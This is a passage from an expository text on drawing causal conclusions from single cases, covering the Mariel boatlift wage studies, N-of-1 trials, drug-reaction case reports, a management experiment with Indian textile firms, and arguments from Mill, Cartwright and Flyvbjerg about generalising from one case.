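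The third objection is that Abadie and colleagues left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. They excluded Finland and Sweden, which had deep financial crises, and also Ireland, which grew extremely fast. The 2011 draft says that this hardly matters, because all three receive a weight of zero when they are included. That answers the objection for the estimated loss, but the excluded countries would also have been in the placebo test. The test is meant to show how often a country without reunification suffers a shock of similar size, and removing countries because they suffered large shocks makes such shocks look rarer. If all three had been included and only Finland had ranked above West Germany, the p-value would have been 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10.

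Other recent work tries to improve the method. Income in rich countries has risen for decades, so two countries can seem to match simply because both have been growing. To address this, *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) splits each country's income into a long-run trend and the ups and downs around it, and matches each part separately. In its estimates, the boom after reunification lasted about one year, compared with three under the usual method.

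Researchers can also put a margin of error around the synthetic West Germany instead of ranking countries. According to a 2026 tutorial, *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, actual income was below the 99 percent range in 7 of the 13 years after reunification. This method avoids the limit of 1 in 17, but researchers have to make assumptions about how far the mixture would have drifted from West Germany after 1990 without reunification. Together, these studies make it likely that reunification lowered West German incomes for at least a decade, but they give much less reason to trust the exact figure of 8 percent.

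### The Cubans who came to Miami

On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to leave could do so from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people crossed to Florida within a few months, many of them in boats organised by Cuban Americans. Most settled in Miami, increasing its labour force by 7 or 8 percent. Around 60 percent had not finished high school, so the number of workers in Miami without a high school diploma grew by about 18 percent.

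Economists have studied the Mariel boatlift closely because it should show whether immigration lowers wages. Immigrants usually move to places where wages are high, which makes it hard to tell how they affect wages. The Cubans went to Miami because Castro let them leave and many had relatives there, and Miami's wages had little influence on their move.

The first major study, Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990), compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa from 1979 to 1985. As Chicago Policy Review's *Immigration and Jobs* explains, these cities had similar economic growth and a similar racial mix. The boatlift appeared to have almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had arrived earlier.

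Card's calculations allowed for chance in which workers the survey reached, but not for events that affect a whole city, such as the closure of a large employer. In 1999 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger showed why this matters with a placebo test. In the summer of 1994 another boatlift seemed about to begin, but the United States diverted the boats to Guantánamo Bay. They used Card's method to analyse 1994 as if the boatlift had reached Miami, and found a significant rise in unemployment among Black workers. The method had found an effect of a boatlift that never happened, so it could also miss the effect of a real one.

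A placebo test works only if the event didn't happen, so even this one is open to dispute. Borjas points out in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017) that many of the diverted Cubans later reached the United States, and that Cuban immigration rose sharply in 1994 and 1995.

Borjas also argues that Card looked at the wrong workers. New arrivals without a high school diploma compete mainly with other people who have none, so an average over a broader group could hide a large effect. Borjas studied non-Hispanic men in Miami aged 25 to 59 who had not finished high school. He compared them with similar men in several groups of cities, including Card's four, others with employment growth similar to Miami's, and a synthetic Miami. He concluded that the wages of the men in Miami had fallen by 10 to 30 percent.

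The survey Borjas used included only about 20 such men in Miami each year. Suppose individual wages typically differ from the average by 50 percent. The average wage of 20 men would then be off by about 11 percent in a typical year by chance. Borjas reduced this error by combining at least three years of data. With 60 men before the boatlift and 60 after it, the estimated change would typically be off by about 9 percent. Chance could easily explain a fall of 10 percent, but not one of 30 percent.

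### Whose wages to count

Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, reached the opposite conclusion within three months of Borjas's first draft. A journal published their revised study in 2019. They built a synthetic Miami from 43 other metropolitan areas and studied all non-Cuban men and women aged 19 to 65 without a high school diploma. Their preferred survey covered about 150 of these people in Miami each year from 1979 and recorded usual weekly pay, which people can report more accurately than the previous year's income. After the boatlift, wages in Miami did not differ significantly from those in the synthetic city, and were slightly higher in most of their samples.

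Peri and Yasenov then divided the workers by sex, age and ethnicity in 27 ways. In the smaller groups, average wages jumped up and down throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and the large fall appeared only in some of these groups. They also criticise Borjas for matching cities on only the last few years before 1980. With so many cities, so few years and such noisy wages, a good match may arise by chance, as Abadie warns.

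Borjas objects that their larger group includes people whose wages were changing for other reasons. More women were taking jobs, for example, and some of the non-Cuban Hispanic workers had immigrated after 1980. He also complained that the first version of their study had counted teenagers still at school as high school dropouts. The revised version starts at age 19, so this complaint no longer applies.

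Borjas's results and those of Peri and Yasenov contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Borjas's sample is between a quarter and a third the size of Peri and Yasenov's. If the men he studied lost 20 percent of their wages and nobody else lost anything, the average for the whole group would fall by only 5 to 7 percent. In 1979, the average wages that Peri and Yasenov took from their survey typically differed from those in the much larger census by about 7 percent, so a fall of 5 to 7 percent would be difficult to see in any one year.

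In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* (2019), Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt explained the disagreement differently. They found that the share of Black men among the Miami workers Borjas studied had risen sharply in 1980, for reasons unrelated to the boatlift. Black men without a high school diploma earned less on average than other men without one, so the sample's average wage would have fallen even if nobody's pay had changed.

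Suppose the Black men in the sample earn $180 a week and the other men earn $280. If the Black share is 40 percent, the average wage is $240. If the share rises to 70 percent, the average falls to $210, a drop of 12.5 percent, even though nobody's pay has been cut. When Clemens and Hunt adjusted for the change in the sample, most of the evidence for a large fall in wages disappeared. Borjas has replied that wages still fell after allowing for race.

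| Study | Workers in Miami | Compared with | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card (1990) | Less-skilled workers, including earlier Cuban immigrants | Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa | Almost none |
| Borjas (2017) | Non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma | Several groups of cities and a synthetic Miami | A fall of 10 to 30 percent |
| Peri and Yasenov (2019) | Non-Cuban men and women aged 19 to 65 without a diploma | A synthetic Miami | None that was significant |
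| Clemens and Hunt (2019) | The same men as Borjas, adjusted for race | The same cities as Borjas | Little evidence of a large fall |

Clemens and Hunt's explanation seems the most convincing, because it accounts for Borjas's result as well as their own. No choice of comparison city can correct for a change in who answers a survey, since that change happened only in Miami. A synthetic control would count it as part of the boatlift's effect.

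The evidence is therefore fairly good that the boatlift did not greatly reduce the wages of less-skilled workers in Miami as a whole. It is much weaker for the men Borjas studied, whose wages may have fallen by 10 percent or not at all. More comparison cities would give a better estimate of how their wages would have changed without the boatlift, but the estimate of how they did change would still come from about 20 men a year.

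## Changing the cause and watching the effect

Nobody could have sent the Cubans home for a few months to see whether wages in Miami recovered, then brought them back to see whether wages fell again. Other causes are easier to remove and restore. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) retells a case reported in 1676 by Richard Wiseman, a surgeon to King Charles II. Wiseman prescribed laced stockings for a patient with badly swollen legs, and the swelling went down enough for the patient to walk a little and go out in a coach. Then somebody persuaded the patient that the stockings might do harm, and the patient stopped wearing them. The legs swelled again, ulcers developed, and the patient went back to bed. Wiseman waited six weeks for the ulcers to heal and then prescribed the stockings again, and the patient recovered.

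Researchers call this sequence of off, on, off, on a reversal design. It compares the patient with stockings to the same patient without them, so age, diet and general health are much the same in both conditions. A rival explanation has to coincide with every change in the sequence, whereas a before-and-after story like Alder's contains only one change. Suppose the patient's legs had a 0.2 probability of improving or getting worse at the right moment by themselves. The probability of this happening at all three changes would be 0.2³, or 0.008.

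Wiseman's last change is weaker evidence than the other two because the patient was already getting better when the stockings went back on. This problem is common when someone chooses when to switch. Suppose a person whose headaches come in waves starts taking a useless pill whenever the headaches are bad and stops whenever they ease. The headaches will improve after the person starts the pill and return after the person stops, however many times the person repeats the experiment.

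### Tossing a coin for the order

The remedy is to choose at random when to switch. In a single-patient (N of 1) trial, a doctor divides the coming weeks into pairs of periods, with one period in each pair on the drug and the other on a placebo. For each pair, the doctor tosses a coin to decide which comes first. The patient records symptoms throughout, ideally without knowing which pill they are taking.

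If the drug does nothing, one period in each pair would have been better than the other anyway, and the coin has a one in two chance of assigning the drug to it. With *n* pairs, the probability that the drug comes out ahead every time by luck is

(1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the smallest one-sided p-value the trial can produce. "One-sided" means it counts only results in favour of the drug. The last column of the table shows how much one disappointing pair weakens the evidence.

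| Pairs | p-value if the drug does better in every pair | p-value if it does better in all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1/32 = 0.031 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1/256 = 0.004 | 0.035 |

The p-value cannot fall below this limit however large the effect is, as with the ranking of West Germany among 17 countries. Someone who would have been equally interested in a harmful effect should double the figures, so that five pairs give 1/16.

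The doctor could also put six periods in random order without pairing them. There are 20 ways to choose which three get the drug, so the smallest p-value would be 1/20 instead of 1/8. But one of these orders puts all three drug periods at the end, when a slowly recovering patient would be at their best. Pairing keeps the two treatments close together in time, so a slow recovery can add at most one period's improvement to the average difference between them.

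In 1986 a group at McMaster University in Canada described a randomised trial on a single patient with poorly controlled asthma. He was taking theophylline along with an inhaler and a steroid, and nobody was sure the theophylline helped. Each pair of treatment periods had one on theophylline and one on a placebo, and neither he nor his doctor knew which was which. After two pairs he ended the trial early because the answer seemed obvious to him, and his doctor drew the same conclusion from his symptom diary. They then found out which pills he had taken when, and his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline.

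With two pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4, or 1/2 if the doctors were open to either result, so the coin tosses added little evidence. The more persuasive evidence is that the difference was large, and that the patient's asthma stayed under much better control after he stopped taking theophylline, even on a lower dose of the steroid.

The McMaster group completed 57 of these trials within two years. According to Mirza and colleagues, 88 percent produced a definite answer, and 39 percent of the doctors changed their treatment plans as a result. The method never became common, partly because preparing identical pills and questionnaires for one person takes a lot of work. When researchers randomly assigned patients to either single-patient trials or ordinary care, they generally found no dramatic benefit from the single-patient trials.

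### When the cause leaves something behind

A reversal design requires the effect to wear off after the cause stops. Suppose a painkiller reduces a patient's pain from 6 to 2 on a ten-point scale, but keeps working through the first half of each placebo period. Average pain on the placebo will then be 4 instead of 6, and the drug will seem half as effective as it is. Doctors try to prevent this by making the periods long or by ignoring the first few days of each. Primary Care Notebook describes a set of single-patient trials of atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The researchers used two-month periods so that the previous treatment could wear off, but admitted that this may have been too short for some patients.

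The background must also be fairly stable. If an infection clears up by itself in the third week, the doctor can learn nothing about the drug from the remaining weeks. A long-lasting condition such as chronic pain works better, even if it varies from day to day, because the doctor can average over several periods.

Finally, whoever judges the effect should not know whether the cause is present. Around 1800 the physician John Haygarth tested metal "tractors", which people used to treat rheumatism, against wooden imitations. The comparison showed that the supposed benefits came from the patients' imagination. Expectations can also produce harm. In 2014 Joy and colleagues reported single-patient trials on seven people who suspected that statins were giving them muscle pain. None of the trials detected symptoms due to the statins, and the patients could continue taking them.

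Alder would fail all these conditions. Suppose its owner tossed a coin each month to choose between salaries and commission. Staff who learned during a salary month which colleague knew most about beds would still know the next month. New houses might fill up halfway through the experiment. Everybody would know which scheme was in force, and the staff would have a reason to act on it. If they sold 100 sofas a month under either scheme but held back 10 orders from each salary month until the next commission month, the records would show 90 sales on salary and 110 on commission. Commission would seem to raise sales by 22 percent even though it had no effect on how many customers bought a sofa.

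This method suits some business decisions better. A shop can play music on randomly chosen days and compare sales, since music on one day will affect few purchases on the next. But most events that people tell stories about happen once and have permanent effects. Germany could not separate again in 1995 to see whether western incomes caught up with those of the synthetic West Germany. Even if it had, the country would already have changed since 1989.

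### Reactions that stop and return

Doctors often see an unplanned version of a reversal design when a drug makes somebody ill. A patient takes a new drug, develops a rash, stops taking the drug, and recovers. If the patient later takes the drug again and the rash returns, the evidence that the drug caused it becomes much stronger. Pharmacologists call the withdrawal "dechallenge" and the second exposure "rechallenge".

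Full evidence of this kind is rare, because few doctors will give a patient a drug that may have harmed them. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* reports on 52 suspected reactions at an Ethiopian hospital in 2025. In 22 of them, the patient improved after stopping the drug or taking an antidote, and in 28 nobody knew whether this had happened. The reaction returned on re-exposure in only 4 cases and did not return in 6, and there was no information for nearly all the rest.

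Doctors must therefore usually judge from the timing and from other possible causes. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* summarises a widely used scale for this from the WHO's collaborating centre in Uppsala. A reaction that follows the drug within a reasonable time counts as "probable" if nothing else explains it, and "possible" if something else might.

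Regulators have still often acted on individual cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* finds that case reports were part of the evidence for 71 percent of the drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and for 35 percent of those withdrawn since 2000. Acting on these reports makes sense even if many of them were weak evidence, because a regulator with a safer alternative doesn't need to be sure that a drug is dangerous before removing it.

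Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that a single well-documented case can sometimes settle whether a drug caused a reaction, even without evidence about timing. They identify four kinds of such cases.

| What the doctor finds | Example | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The drug itself in the damaged tissue | A kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene | A stone with only a trace of the drug may have formed for other reasons |
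| Damage in a place or pattern that only the drug would produce | A mouth ulcer where an aspirin tablet was resting | The needle or the packaging of an injected drug may be to blame |
| A reaction that a physical test can reproduce | A patch of skin that reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light | The drug or the light may irritate the skin by itself, so the test needs controls for both |
| An infection by an organism from the medicine | The same microbe in the patient and in the batch | The two microbes may only look alike |

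Each of these is a smoking-gun test with an exceptionally high likelihood ratio. A stone made of triamterene could hardly form in someone who had never taken the drug, so a doctor doesn't need to see the stone disappear and return. Aronson and Hauben treat re-exposure as a separate source of evidence that can strengthen the case, especially if the patient doesn't know about it or also receives a placebo. They accept that other studies are still needed to measure the risk.

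### A bead in a child's nose

Sometimes one change is enough to show cause and effect, without a reversal or a physical trace. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss". The mother blew into the child's mouth while somebody held the clear nostril closed, and the bead came out.

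To measure how convincing this is, Glasziou and colleagues compare the rate of cure with and without the treatment. The kiss took less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. They count half a cure in those two hours instead of none, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a rate ratio of

(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

If the bead had been equally likely to come out at any moment, the chance that it would come out during the one period when the mother blew would have been about 1 in 720. People find Holland's light switch example convincing for the same reason.

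Glasziou and colleagues treat the effect as a signal and the patient's normal variation as noise. They suggest that a treatment effect is very likely to be real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of getting the result by chance is below 0.01. They chose 10 because a confounder would have to be implausibly strong to produce such a large ratio by itself. Smaller ratios can be badly misleading, as were the ratios of only about 2 in non-randomised studies of the effects of hormone replacement therapy.

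The rule works best for conditions that stay the same or steadily get worse, such as a lodged bead or a cataract. Colds go away by themselves, so a cold that ends after somebody takes a remedy is poor evidence for the remedy. Depression and eczema fluctuate, and migraines come in episodes. To judge a treatment for conditions like these, a doctor will usually need a randomised trial unless the effect is enormous.

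Glasziou and colleagues also consider a port-wine stain, a birthmark that had not changed for ten years and improved within three months of laser treatment. The ratio is (1 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 120), or 80. They call this relatively convincing, and suggest removing any doubt by asking examiners to pick the photograph taken after treatment from a series. Ten years contain 40 periods of three months, so the calculation they used for the bead gives a probability of about 1 in 40, or 0.025, which is above the 0.01 limit in their other rule. Even ten stable years may not be quite enough to meet that limit for a single patient when the effect is slow.

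The evidence from Alder is weaker still. Suppose, as before, that one shop in ten has a 30 percent rise in profit in an ordinary year. Alder had such a rise in its only year on salaries, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which is borderline. But the probability of such a rise by chance is 0.1, ten times the limit.

Both calculations ignore how the case was selected. Glasziou and colleagues point out that doctors are more likely to notice and report a kiss that works, so 1,440 is probably too high. They found one series of 19 children, in which the method worked for 15. They think this is enough to recommend it without a randomised trial, though they would want a trial to compare it with another method that works about as well.

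### A course of therapy that nobody can undo

A therapist cannot easily use any of these methods. Anxiety fluctuates and therapy works slowly, so its effect is hard to detect. The effects of therapy are also meant to last, and withholding it to see whether the patient gets worse may be unethical. In *Causal Inference for Case Studies in Behavioral Health*, Sparkes (2026) proposes a way to draw a causal conclusion from an ordinary course of treatment, without randomisation and without measuring the confounders.

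The idea is to compare which scores are possible with and without treatment, rather than average scores. An exam term might make high anxiety more common without making any new level possible. Sparkes proves that confounders cannot distort the set of possible scores as long as every background circumstance could occur both with and without treatment, a condition statisticians call positivity. Comparing the treatment months with earlier months that nobody measured also requires the patient to remember correctly which levels of anxiety were possible then. Only conclusions about averages require a further assumption, about the shape of people's uncertainty.

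Sparkes applies this to a Greek student whose 19 anxiety scores fell from 10 to 4 over five months of therapy. He starts out 35 percent confident that the therapy made lower scores possible. He puts the probability of the observed scores at 80 percent if it did and 30 percent if it did not, which raises his confidence to 59 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 0.3, which is a guess at the chance that the student would have reported such scores even if therapy had not lowered the range. With 0.6 instead, the belief rises only to 42 percent. Positivity is also doubtful. Every score after the first came from the therapy period, so anything else that changed in the student's life during those months occurred only with treatment. Sparkes argues that nothing else important changed, because the original case report mentions no other change. But a report about therapy could easily leave out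 a new friendship or the end of a difficult course.

Sparkes acknowledges that none of the three assumptions can be tested, and that the method cannot detect a treatment that makes bad days rarer but not impossible. The method does force a therapist to state the assumptions. It also removes the need to measure confounders, but the therapist must instead know what was possible for one person at a time when nobody was observing them.

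### Seventeen textile firms

One case can also provide its own control group if it contains many units that a researcher can treat separately. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of a single AI training run that compare the model's performance on documents that were in its training data with its performance on documents that were not. This method works only if treating one unit does not affect the others, but training on one document changes the parameters the model uses to process all the others.

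Factories owned by one firm also affect each other, because managers copy what works. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) therefore randomised whole firms when testing whether better management raises productivity. Well-managed firms tend to be more profitable, but this may be because profitable firms find it easier to adopt good practices, as J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* notes.

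The experiment began in 2008 with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which each had about 270 employees and together ran 28 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to receive free help from an international consulting company and used the other 6 as controls. In both groups, consultants spent a month studying each participating plant and recommending changes. Only the treated plants then got four months of help carrying them out.

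The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects by type and keeping track of yarn. Most of the plants already recorded defects, but none of the treated ones had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points at the treated plants and by 12 points at the control plants.

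Output at the treated firms rose by 9.4 percent relative to the controls. Productivity, which takes account of the labour and materials used, rose by about 17 percent, and defects fell by roughly half. The researchers estimated from these changes that each treated plant gained about $325,000 a year in profit. These figures measure only the effect of the extra four months of advice, because the control plants had also received a month of it. The effect of the whole programme may have been larger.

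Seventeen firms is a small sample, but there are 12,376 ways to choose 11 of them, so the researchers could calculate how often another random choice would have produced a result at least as large as theirs. A page of the article, reproduced by Verhoogen (2017), gives a p-value of 0.01 for the fall in defects. A shop owner who knew only one of the treated firms could not have done this calculation or known how much of that firm's improvement would have happened without the consultants.

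Switching the treatment off would not have helped that owner. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped some of the new practices, often after a change of manager. But they still used about 20 percentage points more of the 38 practices than the control plants, and their estimated output per worker was 35 percent higher. In the first year after the consultants left, the treated plants had lost only 3 of the 38 percentage points they had gained. Someone running a reversal design at one plant would have seen the practices continue without the consultants, and might have concluded that the consultants had made no difference.

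## Deciding how far the result extends to other cases

Suppose records at Birch, one of the four invented retailers, prove that fixed salaries raised its profit by $0.6 million. The shop owner still has to decide whether they would do the same elsewhere. Philosophers call an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones an induction, and Mill noticed that one instance is sometimes enough to support one, while at other times thousands are not. When a chemist we trust announces the properties of a new substance, we believe that every other sample will have them. A second experiment would only check that the chemist did the first one properly. Yet if a reliable witness reported catching a grey crow in some unexplored region, we would believe the report despite all the black crows that people have ever seen. Mill thought that whoever could explain this difference would have "solved the problem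 of induction".

### How alike the cases are

A single experiment can show the temperature at which all pure gold melts, largely because samples of a pure substance are alike in everything that affects the result. Two pieces of pure gold contain the same kind of atoms, and at normal pressure both melt at 1,064°C. Firms are less alike. Two furniture shops have different staff, customers and rents, and any of these might change how a shop responds to a new pay scheme. Chemists also know from thousands of earlier experiments on other substances that melting points do not vary between pure samples, and without that knowledge one experiment would not be enough.

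Three people each think there is a 50 percent chance that the next case they examine will have some property, but for different reasons. They then find that it does.

| What the person believed beforehand | Confidence about the next case after one instance | After ten instances and no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Either every case has the property or none does | 100% | 100% |
| The share of cases with the property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent | 67% | 92% |
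| Exactly half of all cases have it, in no particular pattern | 50% | 50% |

The chemist is in the first row. An owner who already knew that salaries work at half of all shops, but not which half, would be in the last row and would learn nothing from Birch about the next shop.

Crows are closer to the middle row, where confidence after *n* instances is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Someone who has seen 1,000 black crows and no others should be 99.9 percent confident that the next one will be black. But the probability that the next million will all be black is 1,001 ÷ 1,001,001, or about 0.1 percent, so the same 1,000 sightings are very poor evidence that all crows are black.

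Europeans once had just as much experience of white swans, but they wrongly concluded that all swans are white. Mill asks why we are nevertheless right to reject the Roman writer Pliny's report of men whose heads grow below their shoulders. Most people would say that a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a person's head. They have learned this from other animals, since many species vary in colour and hardly any vary in the position of the head. Mill believed that whatever is true of one case is true of every case of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". The description is short for gold, but for Birch it might be "furniture shops with several experienced salespeople", or it might be so long that it fits only Birch.

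### What a run of successes can show

When cases vary, it matters how many of them somebody has examined. Suppose the owner could pick shops at random and find out for certain whether salaries raised profit at each one, and they did so every time. The true success rate might still be well below 100 percent. A common way to say how far below is to find the rate *p* at which a run of *n* successes would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

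*p*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Statisticians call this the 95 percent lower bound.

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The owner would need 59 successes in a row to rule out every rate below 95 percent.

The same calculation applies to disasters that have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, note that if none of *n* patients has had a complication, its risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can therefore rule out only risks above 5 percent. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, adds that the events must be independent and have a constant probability. Sixty shops that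 belong to one chain and share one manager are not independent, and might provide little more evidence than a single shop.

A bound also leaves out everything the owner knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should include that knowledge, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". There is also no single way to start from no knowledge, and different ways give different estimates. After one success, treating all rates as equally likely gives a 67 percent chance of success at the next shop, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 75 percent. If the owner knew that salaries had worked at 40 of 100 similar shops, Birch would raise the estimate only from 40 percent to 40.6 percent (41 ÷ 101).

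All this assumes that the owner can tell when salaries have worked. Usually the owner sees only whether profit rose, which might have happened anyway, and so needs a second group of shops that kept commission. Say that salaries increase the share of shops with a 30 percent rise in profit from the usual 10 percent to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a p-value of 0.05 or less, each group needs about

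7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

shops, or roughly 60. (The 7.85 comes from the 80 percent and the 0.05.) If salaries increased the share only to 20 percent, each group would need almost 200.

These figures allow for chance but not for bias. Europeans could have counted white swans for another thousand years without learning about the black ones in Australia. Mill says that a lack of known exceptions justifies a universal claim only if we would have heard about any that existed. Suppose salaries work at half of all shops, but owners who did well with them are twice as likely to answer a survey. About 67 percent of the replies will report success. With 20 replies, the margin of error is 21 percentage points, so the true figure of 50 percent is still within it, but with 2,000 replies the margin shrinks to 2 points and the true figure falls outside it.

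### What else has to be in place

In *The Case for Case Studies* (2022), a book on international development, Widner, Woolcock and Ortega Nieto ask when policy-makers can presume that a programme that succeeded in one place will succeed in another. Cartwright answers that no study can show this by itself, whether it examines one village or randomises a thousand. A good randomised trial with a positive result proves that the treatment worked for some of the people enrolled in it. For all the trial shows, they could be the only people in the world it would work for. That may be extremely unlikely, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from outside the trial.

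Cartwright's argument uses a version of Holland's potential outcomes. For each case *i*,

*O*(*i*) = *α*(*i*) × *T*(*i*) + *W*(*i*)

The size of a treatment's effect on a case depends on the case's support factors, such as whether several specialists are there to share customers. A well-balanced trial measures the average effect among the cases enrolled. It contains no information about whether the average effect in another population would be the same.

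To see how badly this can go, suppose salaries raise profit by $0.3 million at shops where several specialists work at the same time. At all other shops, salaries lower profit by $0.1 million. Researchers run a perfect trial in a city where 80 percent of shops have several specialists, and find an average gain of

0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22

or $220,000. In small towns, only 20 percent of shops have several specialists, and the average effect is

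0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02

So the trial was right about the city, but small-town shops that followed its advice would lose $20,000 each on average.

Sometimes a necessary condition is so clearly missing that no calculation is needed. Cartwright points out that no amount of the fertility drug clomiphene will make a man pregnant. Cartwright also borrows an imaginary example from the economist Angus Deaton, in which the World Bank tries to reduce poverty in China by building railway stations in uninhabited deserts. The consultants introduced the textile firms near Mumbai to practices that Japanese factories already used, so the same advice would presumably do little for a factory in Japan.

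Some results can be extended to other places even if Cartwright's argument is right. Doctors in York can usually rely on a drug trial from Leeds, because they have good reason to think people in both cities respond to drugs in the same way. Such reasons are harder to find for pay schemes. A detailed study of one shop can help, because someone who has watched how salaries raise profit there will have a good idea of the conditions that made this possible. The owner can then check whether those conditions exist elsewhere. The full combination may be rarer than it seems. If an effect needs four conditions, and each exists independently at 70 percent of shops, only 24 percent of shops have all four.

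### Cases that ought to go the other way

Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that researchers can sometimes generalise from a single case, contrary to the common view, depending on the case and how they chose it. His first example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle's claim that heavier objects fall faster. Two equal weights dropped together will land together. Glued into one object, they weigh twice as much, so by Aristotle's rule they should fall faster than either did alone. Galileo found this absurd and concluded that weight makes no difference. After the invention of the air pump, people could watch a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum. Lead and feathers are so different that a rule that held for both would very probably hold for most things in between, so nobody had to drop a random sample of objects.

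The political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed in 1975 that researchers could test social theories in much the same way, using "crucial" cases. A least-likely case is one where the theory seems very likely to fail. If its prediction comes true even there, it will probably come true in easier cases. A most-likely case is one where the theory seems very likely to succeed, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. These invented probabilities show why such cases are more informative than ordinary ones.

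| Kind of case | Probability that it fits if the theory is true | Probability that it fits if the theory is false | Ratio if it fits | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Least likely | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Most likely | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

A least-likely case thus works like a smoking-gun test, and a most-likely case works like a hoop test. Each is informative mainly when the result is surprising.

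Flyvbjerg describes a medical clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents were damaging workers' brains. It chose to study a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the clinic found damage there, it could expect to find damage at less careful workplaces too, but finding none would tell it very little about those workplaces. Robert Michels also chose a least-likely case to test his theory that organisations come under the control of a small group. He studied an organisation with strong democratic ideals and little hierarchy, and argued that if even this one was an oligarchy, most others must be.

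In the 1960s the sociologist John Goldthorpe and colleagues used a most-likely case to test the claim that well-paid workers were becoming middle class. They studied Luton, a prosperous English town whose employers were known for high wages and stable jobs. Flyvbjerg reports that they found a separate working-class culture even there, so the claim was probably wrong about less prosperous towns as well.

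### Knowing enough to choose

To call Luton a most-likely case, a researcher has to know how it compares with other towns and which differences matter. Flyvbjerg initially misjudged this when he studied town planning in Aalborg, Denmark. He believed that rational planning was stronger in Aalborg than anywhere else in the country, so he reasoned that if powerful interests could override the planners there, they could probably do so in any Danish town. About halfway through the research, he discovered that Aalborg's Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much more powerful than its equivalents elsewhere. The planners had faced unusually strong opposition, so their defeat was little evidence of what would happen in towns where both sides were weaker. Flyvbjerg had missed this because researchers had published much less about local power than about local planning.

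The clinic's choice also depended on knowledge from outside the case. If some of the workers had come from a dirtier factory where they worked with solvents, they might already have had brain damage, and the careful workplace would not have been a least-likely case.

Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, makes this objection more generally. A researcher must know something about other cases to choose one for special attention or to think of plausible causes, so a study that seems to be about only one case always relies on knowledge of others. Gerring also doubts that a crucial case can settle much, particularly if much research already supports the theory. Eckstein admitted that he could not name a study in which a crucial case had worked as he hoped, and Gerring suspected that this was still largely true three decades later.

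Flyvbjerg is right that a well-chosen case can be much better evidence than a random one, but the extra strength comes from what the researcher already knows about other cases. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the study of human affairs has no predictive theories. Anyone who draws a conclusion about other towns from Luton relies on at least a rough predictive theory, that prosperity is what would make workers feel middle class.

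Some of Flyvbjerg's conclusions from Aalborg also go too far. Local business leaders were making secret deals with politicians to block competition, and Flyvbjerg says this "effectively falsified" the economists' model of self-interested people in free markets. The deals do refute the claim that markets are always competitive. But the business leaders were rigging the market for their own benefit, which is consistent with the model's assumption that people are self-interested.

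Gerring lists what single cases and large samples each tend to do well, and thinks researchers should stop asking which is better in general.

| One case in depth is usually better for | Many cases are usually better for |
|---|---|
| Describing what happened | Explaining why it happened |
| Finding the mechanism | Measuring the size of the effect |
| Explaining one event in detail | Supporting a claim about many places |
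| Claims about what always or never happens | Claims about what usually happens |
| Suggesting new theories | Testing existing ones |

These tendencies have many exceptions. For instance, a single experiment in one town may be better evidence about what makes people vote than a survey of many towns that also differ in other ways.

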